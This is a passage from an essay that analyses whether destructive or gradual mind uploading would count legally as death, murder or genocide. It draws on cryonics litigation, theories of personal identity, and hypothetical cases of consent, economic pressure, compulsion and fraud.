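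A brain cut into thousands of frozen slices meets this definition because it will never work again. A defence lawyer could argue that the brain's functions haven't ceased because a computer now performs them, but the statute refers to the functions of the brain.

Gradual replacement is harder to classify. Suppose that over eight years tiny devices have replaced a teacher's neurons, and she still breathes, eats and teaches. It is hard to imagine a judge ruling that she is dead, although a literal reading of the statute might support that because her original brain has stopped working. A patient with an artificial heart is alive because his blood still circulates, and a court would probably reason the same way about an artificial brain in a living body. The same reasoning would probably apply to milder mergers, such as adding a memory chip to a healthy brain. It would not apply to Moravec's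 patient, because his body dies on the operating table.

Copying a brain without damaging it kills nobody. But if a clinic copies a man's brain on Monday and gives him a lethal injection on Friday because the copy has made him redundant, the clinic has killed him. A destructive scan does the same thing without the four-day gap. A defender of uploading could reply that the injected man loses four days that his copy never had, while a man scanned destructively loses nothing. That difference is real, but murder law protects more than a person's most recent memories.

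The closest real case is that of Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with an inoperable brain tumour. He wanted a cryonics organisation to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his brain, hoping that doctors would one day revive and cure him. In 1990 he asked a Californian court to protect his helpers from prosecution. Reason's *Cold Comfort* quotes a deputy attorney general who called the plan "murder one", and LaBouff (1992) wrote in a law review article that the helpers would probably be breaking the law.

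In *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), the California Court of Appeal wrote sympathetically that Donaldson "wishes to die in order to live", but held that he had no constitutional right to be frozen before his natural death or to have anyone help him do it. *Premortem Cryopreservation Does Not Cause Death* (2017), a blog post, objects that the judges should not have treated the case as one about assisted suicide, because the purpose of freezing him was to revive him later.

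The objection has some force, because it is odd to call a condition irreversible when the plan is to reverse it. But Donaldson's own complaint alleged that his heart and brain would stop irreversibly, and nobody has revived a frozen person. Donaldson lived until 2006, more than twelve years longer than his doctors had predicted.

### Whether the person survives

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person lasts only as long as the brain or body does, so a destructive upload is death. On psychological theories, survival depends on the right kind of continuity of memories and other mental states, so an accurate, conscious upload could be the same person. Chalmers also describes a view on which a person survives as whatever continues them most closely. On this view, the upload would be the original person if the body were gone, but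 not if the body were still alive.

Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive uploading and one that they would. In the first, a scanner copies Dave without harming him. Most people would think that the living Dave keeps his house and friends, and that the digital one is a copy. If the copy isn't Dave while Dave is alive, destroying Dave's body shouldn't turn it into him. In the second, 1 per cent of Dave's brain is replaced each month. No single month seems to kill him, so he should still be Dave after 100 months. If so, it is hard to see why replacing his brain over a few hours, or all at once, would kill him.

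The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload and is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* also makes a positive case for surviving a gradual upload. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that the speed of the upload makes no difference to identity.

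Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is the psychological connection between earlier and later people, rather than identity. If surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into separate bodies, and both patients woke up with his memories, they couldn't both be him, because they would be two people. But Parfit thought the man would have much less reason to fear the operation than to fear death, because he would be psychologically connected to both patients. This view might comfort someone who is considering an upload, but it wouldn't help the clinic in court, because judges in a murder case must decide whether somebody died, even if the death was less bad than most.

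In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive teletransportation, which destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter. 31 per cent leaned towards the view that they would die. A criminal court is unlikely to let a verdict depend on a question that divides experts so evenly, and it could apply the legal definition of death instead.

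After a woman is uploaded, the resulting program might recognise her sister, remember signing the consent form and testify that nobody died. A judge could find the program sincere, and even conscious, and still hold that the woman is dead and the program is somebody new. Parliament could separately let the program keep her house and pay her debts, since the law already treats companies as persons for similar purposes without supposing that they are alive.

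The person who ran the scanner would probably not have a defense just because he honestly believed the patient would survive as an upload. He knew that her heart would stop and that her brain would be in pieces, so he was mistaken only about what legally counts as death, and courts rarely excuse mistakes about the law.

Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading happens, most people will come to see it as survival, because uploaded friends and relatives will seem the same as before. Legislators might then redefine death so that a faithful upload counts as a continued life.

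### Whether the group survives

Even if uploading kills everyone who undergoes it, the group might survive, because groups outlast their members. Almost everyone who was Norwegian in 1900 is dead, but there are still Norwegians. Uploads could carry on a nation or a religion even if each were a new person. But Moravec expected uploads to exchange and merge memories until they mostly remembered other people's experiences. In that case, people might live on in some form while every nation and religion dissolved.

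The answer may also depend on the kind of group. The judges in Akayesu's case defined a national group by a shared legal bond based on common citizenship, so uploads could belong to one if a parliament granted them citizenship. They defined a religious group by shared religion or worship, so uploads could also belong to a church that accepted them, though a church that believed the soul had departed with the body would not. A racial group would be the hardest to preserve, because the judges defined it by hereditary physical traits.

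In his polemic *Uploading*, Filiss calls the technology perhaps the "most perfect (if unintentional) method" of wiping out the human race. He has a point on the narrow reading of "destroy", under which a group survives only if it has living members. The best argument that a group could survive digitally relies on the International Court of Justice's 2015 remark that taking children can affect a group's "capacity to renew itself". A digital nation could renew itself by creating new minds and raising them in its language.

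That is a good answer to a charge of biological destruction, but a weak one to a charge of physical destruction. If the law treats uploading as death, someone who has every living member uploaded intends to kill at least a substantial part of the group, even if the uploads keep the group going. A perpetrator is still liable for a massacre if the group later recovers, and adding digital members afterwards shouldn't change that.

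Under the narrow reading, digital survival is therefore a weak defence as long as destructive uploads count as deaths. The defence is stronger for gradual replacement in living bodies, since nobody has legally died and the members may still be able to have children.

### A free and informed upload

A healthy retired schoolteacher with a good pension asks a clinic for a destructive scan. The staff tell her that her body will die, that the resulting program may not be conscious, and that experts disagree about whether it would be her. She thinks about it for a year and goes ahead.

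If the clinic operates the scanner, it has intentionally caused her death, and in most legal systems a victim's consent is no defence to murder. California's lawyers made that argument against Donaldson. If she starts the machine herself, a court might treat her death as suicide. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has treated enabling a freely chosen suicide as exempt from punishment (BGH 2023). Asking about serious harm separately adds little, because a destructive scan kills her and a milder operation would normally be ordinary surgery if she gave informed consent.

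This isn't genocide, because nobody wants to destroy her group. The harder case is a clinic director who honestly describes the scans and offers them free to one religious minority because he hopes the group will disappear. He has the intent, and if his staff run the scanner, he may also have committed the listed act of killing. The births and child-transfer clauses exclude voluntary choices through the words "imposing" and "forcibly", but Article II(a) lists "killing" without a similar qualifier.

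A court would probably avoid convicting him by treating each volunteer's decision as the real cause of death. That seems right if the volunteers understood what they were doing and could have refused. But judges would have to create this exception themselves, and it would be much harder to justify if the staff had started the machine.

### An upload under economic pressure

Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, presented uploading as a way to keep up with superintelligent machines that would otherwise leave people "excluded from all the really interesting developments". Other people might upload because they can't pay the rent. For example, an accountant's employer might now hire only uploads, which need no food or housing. The accountant could have a destructive scan and keep his career, or stay in his body and live in a hostel.

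If the clinic runs the scanner, this is killing for the same reasons as before. His poverty also makes it harder for the clinic to argue that the decision was his own. Critics of assisted dying in Canada have raised a similar concern about disabled applicants who said they couldn't find affordable housing. But if the pressure comes only from employers and landlords pursuing their own interests, nobody has the intent that genocide requires.

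Prosecutors would have to show that someone created or exploited the pressure in order to end the group. For example, a ministry might stop a minority's food payments and offer to upload its members to a government server for free. Those who accepted would have no genuine choice, so the ministry could not rely on their signed consent. Those who refused would go hungry, which could also bring the case under the conditions-of-life clause.

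If people's bodies stayed alive and healthy, pressuring them to accept gradual replacement might be exploitation, but it would not be killing, and it usually would not be serious harm under the Convention.

### A compulsory upload

In a hypothetical case, police take the members of a minority to scanning centres. The government says it is rescuing them from illness and old age. It gives the resulting programs excellent hardware, and they report that they are happy and still hold religious services.

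Every scan is a killing despite the happy reports, because the people scanned didn't consent, their bodies are dead, and the officials knew they would die. The officials intended every living member of the minority to die. They could argue that they wanted the minority to continue in digital form, and the religious services would support that claim, but a kind motive is no defence. Scanning only one minority would be strong evidence that they were targeting it as a group. If they had scanned people from every community, the killings could still be crimes against humanity, but the intent to target a group would be harder to prove.

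Other compulsory procedures might not kill. A government that copied people's brains by force and then sent them home would violate their rights, and the operation could be terrifying enough to cause serious mental harm. But Article II(b) requires harm that helps to destroy the group, and this harm would not, because people who have been copied can still live and have children.

Forced gradual replacement comes closer, because removing someone's brain without consent is surely serious bodily harm, even if an artificial one keeps her body alive. Prosecutors would still have to show how the procedure helped to end the group, for example by leaving people infertile or letting the government switch them off.

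### An upload sold on a false promise

A company advertises destructive scans with the slogan "You will wake up", but it has no working emulation. It stores the scans on a disk and never runs them.

German judges have dealt with a very similar case. In the Sirius case, which Erkens (2009) describes as famous, a man convinced a young woman that he came from the star Sirius and that a new body was waiting for her in a red room by Lake Geneva. On his instructions, she insured her life in his favour, got into the bath and dropped in a plugged-in hairdryer. She survived, and in 1983 the Federal Court of Justice upheld his conviction for attempted murder. It reasoned that he had hidden from her that she was about to kill herself, since she expected to carry on living on earth in another body.

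The company's customers have made the same mistake, so a court could treat the company as their killer even if they started the scanner themselves. Similarly, under the rules on enforced sterilisation in the ICC's guide, consent obtained by deception isn't genuine. The company would be guilty of mass murder, but not of genocide if it only wanted money.

It is harder to judge a company whose programs work and whose staff sincerely tell customers that they will survive. Many philosophers share the staff's opinion. If the staff don't mention that other philosophers disagree, they have misled their customers, but they haven't lied as the man in the Sirius case did. The customers' families might never discover a mistake, because a program could answer messages exactly as the dead person would have without feeling anything, and, as Chalmers points out, there is no "consciousness meter" to check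 it with.

For genocide, prosecutors would have to show that somebody used the false promise to destroy a group. Suppose a ministry pays for scans only for members of one minority, knowing that the company never runs the resulting programs. The ministry has arranged their deaths, and limiting the subsidy to that minority is evidence that it chose the victims because of their group. Officials might claim they believed in the technology, but that would be hard to accept if they had quietly told their own relatives not to use it.
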